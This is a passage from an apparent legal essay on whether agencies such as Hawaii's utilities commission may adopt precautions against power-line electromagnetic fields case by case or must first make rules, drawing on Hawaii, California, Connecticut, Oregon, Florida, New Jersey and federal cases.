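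An October 1992 order listed the issues for the contested case. The main one was whether the company's route and method of construction were reasonable and better than its other options. The order named the factors to compare: cost, construction time, health effects (including those of the fields), safety, appearance, property values, interference with radio and television, and the general public welfare. After the parties filed written testimony, the commission held a 14-day hearing in April and May 1993.

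### The commission's two standards

The commission approved the application in full on April 7, 1994. On burial, it followed Decision 10620, its May 1990 ruling in an earlier Hawaiian Electric case. In that ruling, the commission accepted that burying lines protects scenic views but stressed that burial is very expensive and that customers pay for it. It would therefore require burial only if a compelling reason outweighed the cost, a stated public policy called for burial, or ratepayers as a whole agreed to bear the expense, and a blocked view alone was not enough.

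In the Waiau case, the commission found no compelling reason to bury the line. It called the health effects of the fields "as yet inconclusive" and decided that these effects and the damage to views did not justify the extra cost. Since every overhead line affects some view and produces fields, the commission also feared that an order to bury this one could prevent any utility from building overhead transmission lines in Hawaii again.

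For the fields, the commission also adopted prudent avoidance, the policy that the Carnegie Mellon group had proposed in the 1980s. The parties acknowledged that the term had no universally accepted definition. The commission used the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) definition "for purposes of this docket" and until another authoritative source defined the term. Under the EPA's definition, people should avoid exposure when doing so is "reasonable, practical, relatively inexpensive and simple", even if the risk is uncertain.

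This is a weaker standard than the Carnegie Mellon group's because it leaves out their systematic search and spending guide. It also requires the measure to be simple, so it could exclude a complicated redesign that was well worth its cost. A utility could tell from the definition that the commission expected it to do something cheap, but not how much to spend.

### Why the court accepted a case-by-case decision

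The residents appealed the commission's final order directly to the state's highest court, as Hawaii law allows. The court presumes that an agency's decision within its expertise is valid, and it does not reweigh the evidence. A challenger has the "heavy burden" of showing convincingly that the order is unjust and unreasonable in its consequences.

The residents mainly argued that Hawaii's procedure act required the commission to write rules before it held the hearing. They wanted rules on when it would order lines buried, how it would weigh the effect on views, and when it would defer to other agencies. They also wanted to know when it would order burial for social equity, because the commission had said only that this would need "additional justification". The residents took this phrase as a sign of an unpublished policy, but the court read it as referring to the many changing considerations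 that arise in a power-line application.

The court first held that an agency may follow its own earlier decisions without rulemaking, relying on its 1989 decision in *Shoreline*. In that case, the commission had ordered a Maui transport company authorized only for irregular routes to stop running a regular one. An intermediate court set the order aside as a rule adopted without the proper procedure, but the state's highest court reversed. It acknowledged that the order could meet the statutory definition of a rule but held that the commission had properly used adjudication procedures. Borrowing from Justice Black's opinion in *Wyman-Gordon*, it said that a precedent "guides future conduct in much the same way" as a new rule, and that courts can review either. The commission could therefore rely on Decision 10620.

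In *Wyman-Gordon*, the labor board's regional office refused to hear arguments against the earlier decision. Hawaii's commission did better by letting the residents present evidence on appearance, cost and health, and they called four witnesses on fields. It is harder to tell whether any evidence could have persuaded the commission to give up the three grounds of Decision 10620, because it did not think this case met any of them.

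The residents also cited *Ainoa*, a 1980 case about unemployment benefits. Hawaii's labor department had printed statements defining when a person was "available for work", and its referees used them to deny claims. The court had held that these statements were rules, but it distinguished *Ainoa* because the department had set its criteria before the hearings, where they were not in dispute. An agency may thus develop a standard in a contested case and apply it in the next, but it needs a rulemaking if it sets the standard beforehand and gives it to hearing officers to apply.

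The court then applied the two situations from the Ninth Circuit's *Union Flights* decision to decide whether the commission had abused its discretion by proceeding by order. The commission had not evaded the procedure act, because it had no recent rule to amend and no rulemaking under way, and no statute required it to write rules on burying lines.

On undue hardship, the court relied on its 1983 decision in the *Lifeline Rates* case. When Hawaiian Electric applied for a rate increase, some parties urged the commission to adopt lifeline rates, which are reduced rates for basic household use. On appeal, these parties argued that the commission should first have written rules on what supporters of such rates had to prove. The court rejected this because they had accepted the contested case without objection, had received an extensive hearing, and could have petitioned for a rule. It found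 that the same was true of the Waiau residents. They had about two years to petition, and the commission would have had 30 days to either start a rulemaking or deny the petition and explain why. They had also been able to cross-examine witnesses, and the commission had made detailed findings.

This part of the opinion is less convincing. Hardship in the *Union Flights* sense concerns people who relied on an earlier policy, and the residents had relied on none, since Decision 10620 had been against them from the start. The court's reasons show only that they objected late and had a fair hearing. The court also held it against them that they had agreed to the list of issues. But by the court's own dates, the commission admitted them more than four months after the order containing the list, so they presumably accepted it when they joined. The petition would also have been a limited remedy,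 because if the commission had refused it, the residents could not have appealed to the supreme court under the procedure act, and the court left open whether they could have sued in a lower court.

The court followed *Chenery* in holding that the commission had too little experience with power-line fields to lay down a rigid rule on prudent avoidance. The commission had found that researchers had not established a causal link between the fields and any harm to health, and three of the residents' four witnesses accepted that health effects were not conclusively proven. The court thought the scope of prudent avoidance might change as the commission learned more. It concluded that the commission could adopt the EPA's definition in a contested case and apply it in the same case.

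The court's reasoning works better for the choice of a route than for the decision on burial. Cost, property values and the number of nearby houses vary from line to line, and the court was right that they did not suit a rigid formula. But the commission had refused burial for a general reason, that every overhead line produces fields and affects views. Under Justice Holmes's distinction in the Denver tax cases, a rule can settle a claim that applies equally to everyone. The commission had in effect adopted a rule that inconclusive evidence about fields does not justify burial. It could have published that rule for comment and still decided the routes one by one.

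The residents' last procedural point was that the commission had no procedure by which ratepayers could consent, though their consent was the third ground of Decision 10620. The court answered that the public could speak at the hearing, apply to become parties, and comment while the company was choosing its route. These options let individuals give their views but could not show whether Hawaiian Electric's customers as a whole would pay to bury the lines. The third ground, as the commission had written it, gave the residents very little to use.

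### The geothermal permit that needed a rule

Four years earlier, in *Aluli v. Lewin* (1992), the Hawaii Supreme Court had stopped a project because the agency had no rules for the gas it would emit. Activists challenged a state permit that allowed True/Mid-Pacific Geothermal Venture to drill twelve exploratory and developmental geothermal wells on the slopes of the Kilauea volcano. The wells would emit hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas. Hawaii's air pollution statute told the director of health to refuse a permit unless the operation appeared to comply with the department's rules and the state's air quality standards. The department had no rules for hydrogen sulfide and was still drafting them when it issued the permit in September 1989, with 26 special conditions, six of them on hydrogen sulfide.

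The department said it had not made a rule because the conditions applied only to this permit and would not affect later applicants. The court thought this was a reason to require a rule, because if so, the department could set a different standard for each applicant and its discretion was "unbridled". The court also reasoned that the public should have a say because setting an emission limit involves balancing interests as well as assessing the science. The trial judge had heard evidence on the six conditions and found that they protected the environment well enough, but the court said this was not his job. It ordered True to stop any construction under the permit that would emit hydrogen sulfide, and ordered the department to write rules.

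The Supreme Court of Hawai`i gave three reasons for deciding the power-line case differently from the hydrogen sulfide case. The air pollution statute tied permits to rules, but no similar statute governed the burial of power lines. In the hydrogen sulfide case, the health department had bypassed a rulemaking that was already under way. Finally, the harm from hydrogen sulfide was undisputed, so the department could set definite standards, whereas the health effects of power-line fields were uncertain.

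The statutory reason is the strongest, because the 1992 opinion ends by concluding that, without rules, the law required the department to refuse the permit. That opinion also mentions the pending rulemaking, as part of the facts. The argument from certainty comes mostly from the later court. In 1992 the Hawaii Supreme Court called it undisputed that the wells emitted hydrogen sulfide, and inferred from the permit application that both sides thought the emissions might cause air pollution. It did not say that a less certain hazard would have excused the department from writing rules.

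Part of the *Aluli* opinion would support the power-line residents. The court warned that future applicants would have no official source of guidance and that people outside the case might have wanted to comment, and both concerns apply to transmission lines. The best answer is that the health department denied that its conditions meant anything for the next applicant, while the utilities commission treated Decision 10620 as a precedent. The commission explained the Waiau decision in terms of that precedent, which gave the next utility some guidance. An agency may insist that a condition is unique to one permit to avoid appearing to make a rule, but *Aluli* suggests that this can weaken its position.

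### A precaution the applicant did not have to resist

The people who challenged the Waiau order wanted more protection than the commission had given. Hawaiian Electric received everything it had applied for and defended the order on appeal. The commission approved burying the smaller lines along the highway, but the company had proposed that itself. The court's account mentions no detour or redesign that the commission imposed because of the fields. The court therefore never considered whether uncertain evidence can justify a costly condition that an applicant opposes.

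An unwilling utility would have had several arguments that the residents lacked. If the commission had suddenly abandoned Decision 10620 and demanded burial, the company could have claimed the hardship that *Union Flights* describes. It could also have challenged the evidence. Hawaii's review statute lets the court reverse findings that are clearly erroneous on the whole record. Most of the residents' witnesses conceded doubt, so a finding that the fields cause disease would have been hard to defend. A finding that it is sensible to avoid them cheaply would have been much easier to defend. The EPA's wording would also have helped the utility, because it covers only relatively inexpensive measures, and the commission itself did not consider burial to be one.

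But some of the court's reasoning would work against a utility. The order would still be presumed valid, and a company that had taken part in the hearing without petitioning for a rule would get the same answer as the parties in *Lifeline Rates*.

The case also did not settle whether the commission had the authority to act against the fields. The agreed list of issues included health effects, and the residents' appeal did not challenge the commission's power to consider them.

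### Hawaii's burial criteria become statute

*Undergrounding Public Utility Lines* (Martin 1999), a study by the state's Legislative Reference Bureau, describes how the legislature became involved. In 1991 the commission said it did not generally require Hawaiian Electric to bury 138-kilovolt lines. It told the company to consider burial in future applications and asked the legislature to address when utilities should bury lines and who should pay. The legislature passed a law on the subject in 1994, shortly after the Waiau order, but the court did not rely on it when deciding the appeal two years later.

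Section 269-27.6 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, the current law on overhead and underground construction of high-voltage transmission lines, has criteria similar to the three grounds of Decision 10620, with some significant changes.

| Decision 10620 (1990): no burial unless | Current statute: the commission must consider |
|---|---|
| A compelling reason outweighs the cost | Whether a benefit outweighs the cost |
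| A stated public policy requires burial | Whether a government policy requires burial and the agency behind it commits money for the extra cost |
| Ratepayers as a whole consent to pay | Whether a government agency or anyone else will pay the extra cost |

The first test is easier to meet because the reason for burial no longer has to be compelling. The second is stricter because a policy now counts fully only if the agency behind it provides money. The third replaces ratepayers' consent, which nobody knew how to obtain, with an offer of payment that the commission can verify. The commission weighs these factors along with "any other relevant factors" and the recommendation of the state's consumer advocate, so it could order burial even if nobody offered to pay.

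The 1994 law had only allowed the commission to consider such factors. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Utility Lines* (1997), approved ten months after the court's ruling, required it to. The legislature found that existing law did not sufficiently direct the commission to weigh public support for burial or to look beyond the short-term cost of construction. For new lines of 138 kilovolts or more, it required specific findings on nine factors, including construction and repair costs over the life of the line, the risk of damage, public sentiment, and how much exposure to fields an overhead line would cause compared with an underground one. The utility must evaluate each factor in its application and support that evaluation. Martin reports that stricter bills that year, which would have made burial the norm for all utility lines in urban areas, failed.

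The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to the Underground Construction of High-Voltage Electric Transmission Lines* (2021) made voluntary burial easier. A utility does not need the commission's approval for a line if someone else pays the whole extra cost of putting it underground. The utility must file a report, and it may presume it can proceed if the commission takes no action within 60 days.

The legislature thus left the commission to decide each line separately and specified the factors it must consider. The statute does not mention prudent avoidance and contains no field-strength limit or spending figure. Martin thought the balancing it requires was almost impossible to do accurately, because the law provides no way to measure the benefits. She noted that neither federal nor Hawaii officials had adopted a standard for the fields, and she left any recommendation on them to the state's health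 department.

### California's 4 percent

The California Public Utilities Commission opened a general investigation into power-line fields in 1991 and adopted a policy in 1993 for the utilities it regulates. The available studies did not establish a health hazard, but the commission thought that public concern and scientific uncertainty justified some action. It required utilities to take every measure that reduces the fields at no cost, as well as the low-cost measures that it approved when certifying each project. It defined low-cost as about 4 percent of the total project cost, a benchmark it can exceed. A measure had to reduce the fields noticeably, but the commission did not set a target for the size of the reduction.

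For a $50 million line, the benchmark is $2 million. The $29.9 million Waiau line would have had a budget of about $1.2 million.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), one of the state's large utilities, turned the policy into design guidelines in 1994. A no-cost measure is a design change, such as rearranging the wires, that weakens the magnetic field without raising the price. A low-cost measure costs about 4 percent or less of the project budget and reduces the field by about 15 percent or more at the edge of the right-of-way, the strip of land that the line occupies. PG&E gives schools and licensed day care centers the highest priority, followed by homes, then commercial and industrial sites, and finally unpopulated land. If it cannot treat all the areas in a group equivalently, it gives none of them low-cost measures. This prevents favoritism between neighborhoods, but it could leave every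 house on a route without these measures even when the budget would cover half of them.

The guidelines applied the 4 percent separately to each part of a project. For a $50 million project with a $40 million line and a $10 million substation, PG&E would have $1.6 million to spend on the line and $400,000 on the substation, and it could not spend the $400,000 on a stretch of line beside a school. In a draft decision on one PG&E project, the Jefferson-Martin line, the California Public Utilities Commission proposed a single budget for the whole project, which PG&E was willing to accept. Residents near the route wanted more, and one group asked for a limit of 1 milligauss (a unit of magnetic field strength) at the edges of residential properties. PG&E calculated that the fields at some homes would reach 22.5 milligauss during peak summer demand. The draft rejected the limit because the science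 could not support a numerical standard, and it relied on the no-cost and low-cost measures instead. For example, it directed PG&E to place the wires in a triangle unless an obstacle prevented it, and to lay underground sections at least 11 feet deep near schools.

The California Public Utilities Commission opened a rulemaking in August 2004 to review the policy. In its *Opinion on Commission Policies Addressing Electromagnetic Fields Emanating from Regulated Utility Facilities* (2006), it said that it still could not determine whether the fields had a significant, verifiable link to ill health. It kept the 4 percent benchmark and applied it to linked lines and substations together. It also told its staff to review new studies, and promised that if those studies pointed to harm, it would reconsider the policy, in a new rulemaking if necessary.

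In that decision, the California Public Utilities Commission preferred the term "low-cost/no-cost" to "prudent avoidance" because it thought the first term made the purpose clearer. But its later *EMF Issues* calls the same policy prudent avoidance, and says spending may exceed 4 percent if a project's unique circumstances justify it.

A percentage is easy to calculate, but it depends on the price of the line, not on how many people live near it. A $50 million line has a $2 million budget whether it passes ten houses or a thousand. Under the fee that the Carnegie Mellon group suggested, at $2,000 a person, $2 million would correspond to sparing 1,000 people, and the amount would vary with the population along the route. PG&E's priorities only partly correct this, because they affect where the money goes but not how much there is. The power to exceed the benchmark helps when a cheap line has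 an expensive problem, but the utility then loses the certainty that the percentage was meant to provide.

### Connecticut's best practices

The Connecticut Siting Council, which approves new transmission lines in the state, issued its *Electric and Magnetic Field Best Management Practices* (2007) in response to a 2004 statute, Public Act 04-246. The Council had followed a cautious policy on the fields since 1993, and it used California's benchmarks as a model for the 2007 document.

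An applicant first designs the line according to good utility practice, including any no-cost ways to reduce the magnetic field. The applicant then adds low-cost features where the line runs next to homes, schools, day care centers, youth camps or playgrounds. The guideline for spending on these features is 4 percent of the cost of the first design, including related substations, or $2 million for a $50 million design. The added features should reduce the field at the edge of the right-of-way by at least 15 percent along the stretches where the applicant spends the money.

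Both percentages are only guidelines. The Council did not want to exclude an effective measure just because it cost slightly more than 4 percent, or to discourage utilities from finding one that cost less. It will accept minor increases above 4 percent in unique circumstances, but it expects a larger reduction in return.

The document also explains why burial was a less obvious precaution than the residents on Oahu assumed. Soil does not block magnetic fields. Underground cables lie only three to five feet below the surface, so the field directly above them can be quite strong, although it weakens faster to the sides than the field of an overhead line. Burying the cables reduces the field mainly because the wires can be placed closer together, where their fields partly cancel out. Burial may therefore help people who live beside the route, but the benefit is less clear for those who walk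 over it every day.

By 2007 the Council had far more research than Hawaii's commission had in 1994, but the main uncertainty remained. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified the magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" in 2002. Two pooled analyses had found an association with childhood leukemia at average exposures above 3 to 4 milligauss, but animal studies did not support it, and the World Health Organization did not consider the evidence strong enough to show that the fields cause the disease. The Council concluded that the evidence did not justify a limit on field strength. It called the limits some other states had set at the edge of the right-of-way arbitrary, as the Carnegie Mellon group had suspected in 1989. New York, for instance, had chosen 200 milligauss because that was the highest level calculated for its existing 345-kilovolt lines.

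The more demanding precaution in Connecticut came from the legislature, which restricted overhead 345-kilovolt lines next to homes, schools, day care centers, youth camps and playgrounds, as far as the technology allows. A utility that objects to the cost of burying such a line must therefore contest the statute, and the Council does not have to show that the fields are dangerous enough to justify the expense.

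### Predictability and ease of revision

A utility planning a line in California knows before it applies that it must use the no-cost measures and budget about 4 percent for the rest. Connecticut uses the same figure, but it is a little less certain there because the Council calls its guidelines "constructive, rather than absolute" and hears evidence on new research in each case. In Hawaii, a utility knows which factors the commission will examine, but not how much weight each will carry or how much to spend on reducing the fields. This uncertainty matters most early on, when changing the route or the arrangement of the wires costs little. If the utility learns the commission's view only after buying easements, the same precaution will cost more and may no longer count as prudent avoidance.

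Hawaii's commission can revise its policy most easily, at least for the definition of prudent avoidance. It adopted the definition for one docket and can change it in the next if it gives its reasons. It has less freedom over burial, because only the legislature can alter the statutory factors. California's commission took 17 months, from August 2004 to January 2006, to review its policy and keep the benchmark. It can depart from the benchmark for an unusual project without reopening the policy, so the slow review matters mainly if the science changes for all lines at once. Connecticut's Council has promised to revise its document as research develops, and guidance is normally quicker to change than a regulation. But the restriction on overhead 345-kilovolt lines will stay until the legislature amends it, even if later studies find no harm from the fields.

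California and Connecticut also kept individual decisions. In both states the general policy sets the approximate budget, and the order on each line specifies which measures to buy and where. This would have answered much of the Waiau residents' complaint about procedure, since they could have commented on the budget before any route was at stake and then argued about their own street at the hearing. They probably still would not have gotten the line buried, because the commission thought burial far too expensive to count as a low-cost measure.

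## When the law requires a rule first

Hawaii's utilities commission could adopt prudent avoidance in a single power-line case partly because no statute required it to write rules on the subject first. Legislatures sometimes do require this, either for one kind of standard or for a whole state government. Courts in some states infer the requirement from the wording of a statute or the breadth of a policy. An agency can also face legal trouble if it enforces a document it calls guidance as though it were a regulation.

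### Statutes that put rules before permits

Troiano (1975), in *Rulemaking or Adjudication in Administrative Policy Formation*, gives two federal examples of statutes that require rules. The coal mine safety act of 1969 required mandatory safety standards and set the procedure for adopting them. The Food and Drug Administration had to set food standards on the record of a formal hearing. The agency now also needs a rulemaking to set a standard for all tobacco products, although it decides on new products one application at a time. *Chenery II* does not free an agency from such a requirement, because that decision concerns agencies whose statutes allow both rulemaking and case-by-case decisions.

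Other statutes require an agency to adopt rules before it issues permits. Hawaii's air pollution statute had this effect in *Aluli v. Lewin*, and Oregon's energy siting act had it for nuclear plants. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of Portland Gen. Co* (1977) summarizes the Oregon case, which lawyers usually call *Marbet*. Portland General Electric applied in December 1972 for a state certificate to build two nuclear plants at Pebble Springs. Opponents intervened to contest the plants' safety, but the state siting council recommended approval.

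The Oregon Supreme Court reversed in March 1977. The act required the council to set standards by rule before it considered individual applications, but most of the council's "standards" only required applicants to submit information. The court accepted as barely sufficient a requirement that applicants show access to the money to build and run the plant. The council had set no test of its own for competence to build, and it could not rely on the federal rules for nuclear construction. It had also equated the need for power with demand, although need was a policy judgment.

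The remedy was milder than the holding, because the court sent the case back and let the council develop some of the standards during the same proceeding. According to a note on the case in OregonLaws' *Powers and duties*, the council could refine its standards there as long as it allowed public input. The court preferred rulemaking but accepted a contested case in which outsiders could intervene and argue about the policy. Hawaii's court was stricter in *Aluli* and required rules first.

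When an agency fails to make a required rule first, the applicant usually bears the consequences. Portland General Electric waited more than four years, then lost its approval because of the council's failure. Justice Bryson, dissenting in *Application of Portland General Elec. Co*, complained that the company and the public would have to pay for more hearings, and that energy consumers would eventually pay through their rates and taxes.

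### Florida's presumption in favor of rules

Florida applies a similar requirement across its state agencies. In *Citizens of Florida v. Mayo* (1978), the state's Supreme Court treated rulemaking by the utilities commission as discretionary and said that it could not require the commission to adopt a specific rule. The legislature removed that discretion in 1991 with *Section 120.535*. The current version, section 120.54(1)(a) of the *2025 Florida Statutes*, begins, "Rulemaking is not a matter of agency discretion." An agency must put every statement that meets the definition of a rule through rulemaking "as soon as feasible and practicable". The definition resembles the federal one but covers only statements of general applicability.

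The law presumes that rulemaking is feasible unless the agency proves that it has not had enough time to acquire the knowledge and experience it reasonably needs, or that related matters are not sufficiently resolved. It also presumes that rulemaking is practicable to the extent needed to give fair notice, unless the agency proves that detail or precision would be unreasonable in the circumstances, or that the question is so narrow that only an adjudication of one party's circumstances can practically resolve it.

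These exceptions are close to the reasons Justice Murphy gave in 1947 for letting agencies decide case by case, such as inexperience with a problem or variation in it. But in federal court the challenger must show that the agency abused its discretion, while in Florida the agency must prove that an exception applies. The exception for inexperience also becomes harder to use as an agency decides more cases. A Florida commission deciding its first case on power-line fields could probably use it. By its tenth case, the commission would have experience with power lines, even if scientists still disagreed about the fields. It might then argue that the science was a related matter that remained unresolved, but a court could reply that the commission can adopt a rule for acting when the science is unresolved.

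Section 120.57 of Florida's procedure act enforces the requirement by forbidding an agency to decide a party's substantial interests based on an unadopted rule. If an agency refused a utility a permit under an unwritten policy on schools, the utility could therefore challenge the refusal without showing that the policy was unwise.

Florida also restricts the power to write rules. Agencies have no inherent rulemaking authority, and the Florida Legislature's *2010 Florida Code* (2010) required a specific law to implement in addition to a general grant of authority. It was not enough for a rule to be reasonable and related to the statute's purpose. An agency could therefore be unable to impose a general precaution against a newly suspected hazard, because it may not apply one without a rule and may lack the specific authority to adopt that rule. It would then have to decide each application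 on its own facts or ask the legislature for more power.

### New Jersey's six factors

New Jersey's courts decide whether an agency must make a rule first by weighing features of the agency's decision. The leading case is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Metromedia, Inc. v. Director, Div. of Taxation* (1984). Metromedia owned radio and television stations in New York City and Philadelphia whose signals reached New Jersey. It reported no advertising income from New Jersey for 1972 to 1975 because it sold its advertising elsewhere. After an audit in 1978, the state's tax director assigned part of each station's receipts to New Jersey according to its "audience share". WNEW-TV, for example, had 29.1 percent of its audience in New Jersey, so the director counted $6.6 million of its roughly $22.7 million in 1972 receipts as New Jersey receipts. The proportion of Metromedia's business that New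 Jersey could tax that year rose from about 1.2 percent to 3.5 percent.

The court found the method reasonable and within the director's statutory powers, but held the assessment invalid because he had not adopted the method by rule. He had admitted at trial that it would apply to all broadcasters in the same situation. Three justices dissented.

The court listed six factors that point toward a rule and said that these factors could decide a case "either singly or in combination". Suppose a utilities commission refuses one company's overhead power line because the route passes a school, and explains that it will refuse every overhead line within 300 feet of a school until scientists know more about the electric and magnetic fields. The commission's statute requires only that lines serve the public interest.

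| Factor pointing toward a rule | The commission's policy on schools |
|---|---|
| It covers a large part of the industry or the public | Yes. It covers every utility that builds lines, and customers pay for the detours |
| It applies uniformly to everyone in the same situation | Yes. The commission allows no exceptions |
| It operates only in future cases | Partly. It also decides the pending application |
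| It sets a standard that the statute does not state or clearly imply | Yes. The statute does not mention schools or distances |
| It is new, or clearly changes the agency's position | Yes. The commission has never announced it before |
| It interprets the law or decides general policy | Yes. The commission is choosing how cautious to be |

The commission would probably lose. Applying the policy to the pending line would not help, because the court in *Metromedia* called the audience method "essentially prospective" even though the director had used it on past tax years. The commission's best defense would be that New Jersey's definition of a rule excludes findings in contested cases. The court rejected this defense, partly because the director had not developed the method from a hearing record. A commission that had heard two weeks of testimony on fields and schools would have a better argument,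 but that testimony would concern only one route, and the policy would cover all of them.

If the commission had instead refused the line because it ran 60 feet from a classroom and a detour over empty land would cost only $150,000, the first two factors would weigh against requiring a rule, and the refusal would look like an ordinary adjudication. Hawaii's prudent avoidance policy falls between these examples because it applied to all lines in principle, but its results depended on the cost of avoiding exposure on each route. The New Jersey court had accepted an earlier tax adjustment partly because it might not apply in the same way to every similar company.

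New Jersey's fifth factor makes the novelty of a policy a reason to require a rule, which conflicts with *Chenery II*, the federal decision under which the novelty of a problem is a reason to let the agency proceed by order. The factor also counts an earlier adjudication as a prior statement of the policy, so the first company to face a new precaution has a stronger objection than the second. This protects the first company from surprise but does little for people who never had a chance to comment.

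In *Canon Financial Services, Inc. v. Director, Division of Taxation*, a New Jersey court relied on the test to set aside the part of a 2017 tax assessment that used a new five-factor formula without rulemaking.

### An Oregon dentist's license

Oregon's courts ask what kind of task the legislature gave the agency. The Oregon Supreme Court's *Megdal v. Oregon State Board of Dental Examiners* (1980) concerned a dentist with offices in Oregon and California. The state board found that he had obtained malpractice insurance for dentists who worked for him in California by leading the insurer to believe they worked in Oregon. It revoked his Oregon license for "unprofessional conduct".

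Justice Hans Linde saw three possible meanings in that phrase. It could refer to standards that the profession already recognized, which the board would have to find as a matter of fact. It could express the legislature's own standard, which the board would interpret. Or it could direct the board to make new standards, in which case the board could not punish anyone under the phrase until it had made them. Linde chose the last meaning, partly because the legislature had told many other licensing boards to define professional conduct by rule. The board had no rule against insurance fraud, and another hearing could not cure that error, so the court reversed the revocation.

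Linde's reasoning bears on precaution because he separated technical questions from policy. Textbooks and the practice of competent dentists may show whether a technique is safe, but he wrote that disputed ethical standards are often "more an issue of policy and values than of the state of the art". A decision to avoid a possible hazard involves both kinds of question. Engineers can calculate the field at a school fence, but how much a community should pay to reduce it is a question of policy.

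Three justices agreed with the result but called it a "fiction" that the legislature had intended to require rules. They would have relied instead on the court's own power to demand standards, because the dentist could lose his profession, the statutory phrase was particularly vague, and his conduct did not clearly fall within the phrase's accepted meaning. These reasons would favor the commission more in a case about a new power line, since a refused applicant usually loses less than a professional whose license is revoked.

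*Megdal* does not require rules for every vague statutory term. In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Trebesch v. Employment Division* (1985), the state had denied extended unemployment benefits to someone who had not made a "systematic and sustained effort" to find work. The court said that agencies may generally interpret their statutes by adjudication, rulemaking or both. It is hard to decide whether an agency applying a phrase like "public interest" is interpreting a standard or creating one. A precaution against an unproven hazard looks more like creating a standard, especially when it includes a number that is not in the statute.

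### Guidance that staff treat as binding

Agencies also write manuals, circulars and letters that explain how they intend to apply the law. The federal Administrative Procedure Act lets them do this without notice and comment because such documents are not supposed to bind anyone. In practice, staff may follow them as strictly as they follow regulations.

In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), power companies and industry groups challenged Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance on air pollution permits, most of which state officials issue. Federal regulations required these permits to include periodic monitoring where the underlying emission standard had none. In the 1998 guidance, the EPA told states to review existing monitoring and strengthen it where it was inadequate, even if the standard already required some testing. The EPA argued before the D.C. Circuit that the document was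 not final and pointed to a closing paragraph that described it as guidance only.

The court gave that paragraph no weight. It treated a document as binding in practice if headquarters expects field staff to follow it, if the agency bases enforcement on it, or if permit officials have reason to think the agency will reject permits that depart from it. The court set aside the whole document because the EPA had expanded its regulation without rulemaking.

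The Fifth Circuit followed similar reasoning in *Texas v. EEOC* (2019). In 2012, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had issued guidance warning that a blanket refusal to hire people with criminal records could amount to unlawful discrimination. Texas, which barred people with felony convictions from some state jobs, challenged the guidance. The court found that the guidance bound the commission's staff to a particular method of analysis and told employers which practices would be safe. Because Congress had not authorized the commission to make substantive rules under the employment discrimination statute, the court barred it from treating the guidance as binding. Notice and comment would not have supplied the missing authority, just as it would not help a Florida agency without specific authority.

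State courts have reached similar results with benefits manuals. The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 183* notes that *Burke v. Public Welfare Division* (1977) held that a food stamp manual's provision counting tribal land payments as income was a rule. The provision was invalid because the public had not taken part in its adoption.

Connecticut's best management practices for power lines are easier to defend because the Siting Council treats its figures as guidelines. If its staff began returning every application that budgeted 3.9 percent instead of 4, a utility could fairly argue that the guideline had become a rule.

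### What survives of *Morton v. Ruiz*

The Supreme Court seemed to go further in *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974). Ramon Ruiz, a member of the Papago tribe, lived about 15 miles from his reservation in Arizona. When a strike closed the copper mine where he worked, he applied to the Bureau of Indian Affairs for assistance. The bureau refused because its internal manual limited the program to people living on reservations. The Court unanimously ruled for Ruiz. It found that Congress had also meant the money for people living near reservations, and that the bureau had not published the limit, although its own manual required it to. The Court also wrote that the bureau could not decide eligibility "on an ad hoc basis".

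The Court did not later adopt the broad reading of this case, under which an agency must write rules before it refuses anyone a benefit. Two months after the decision, *Bell Aerospace* left the choice between rules and orders largely to the agency. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Court let the Indian Health Service end a program for disabled children without notice and comment.

Three parts of *Ruiz* remain useful. An agency must follow its own procedures when they protect individuals. It generally cannot use a policy against someone if it failed to publish the policy as the law required, unless the person actually knew of it. Courts also still look to the case when they distinguish rules that affect individual rights from internal statements. *Ruiz* is better known for saying that running a program requires an agency to make rules to fill gaps left by Congress, but that sentence has lost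 much of its importance. The Court quoted it in *Chevron*, the 1984 decision on deference to agencies, which *Loper Bright* overruled. *Ruiz* would therefore help a utility refused under a secret staff manual much more than one refused in a reasoned order after a hearing.

### Who should be heard when the science is unsettled

The strongest argument for requiring a rule is that scientific uncertainty makes a decision more political. If studies had established that a certain field strength causes leukemia, a hearing could determine whether a proposed line would reach it. The company and the neighbors would have reason to test the evidence, and cross-examination would help. When the studies are inconclusive, the commission must decide how much to spend on a harm that may not exist, who should pay, and whether the applicant or the neighbors should lose if neither side can prove its case. Engineers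 have no special authority on these questions, and the answers affect customers and towns outside the proceeding.

Mayton (1980), in *The Legislative Resolution of the Rulemaking Versus Adjudication Problem in Agency Lawmaking*, found this concern in the history of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Senate committee wrote that an agency's knowledge "is rarely complete" and that it must learn the viewpoints of those its regulations will affect. Mayton concluded that Congress had made rulemaking the only way to develop general policy. The Supreme Court had already taken a different view in *Bell Aerospace*, so his account is more useful for explaining why comment matters than for stating current law.

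Mayton also reports a small test of what agencies miss in individual cases. The labor board required employers to bargain with unions before subcontracting their members' work, on the theory that discussion often resolves such problems. When Merton Bernstein, a law professor, sent labor and management a questionnaire about the requirement, a typical respondent said the parties only went through "the pretense of bargaining". The answers cannot show that the requirement never helped, but they came from people the board would not normally have heard when deciding a case.

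Adjudication also distributes costs unevenly. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, cited Richard Pierce's administrative law treatise in a dispute with the state's utilities commission. Pierce observes that the party in an adjudication bears the whole cost of an adverse decision while others in the industry learn the result for free, and that regulators can choose their targets. The second point matters less in licensing, where companies choose when to apply.

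A rule written too early can preserve a bad guess, which is one reason Murphy let inexperienced agencies decide case by case. For example, a limit on average field strength would do little good if brief peaks turned out to be the hazard, but utilities would already have designed their lines to meet the limit. Troiano answers that an agency's inexperience may itself be a reason to ask outsiders for information through rulemaking. Inexperience is a good reason to invite comment, but it does not show that the agency should then adopt a numerical limit.

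Each argument is right about part of the decision. Another leukemia study will not do much to clarify how much customers should pay for an uncertain benefit or who should bear the burden of persuasion, so a commission can put those choices out for comment early. The best field measure or wire arrangement may change with the next experiment, so it is safer to decide these in individual cases or under a rule with a fixed review date. California's 4 percent benchmark mostly follows this division.

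An agency still has pending applications to decide while it writes its rule, and the delay that Bryson complained about can be expensive. The Florida Legislature addressed this by barring agencies from delaying implementation of a statute while they adopt rules, unless the statute expressly requires them to wait.

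## How much evidence a precaution needs

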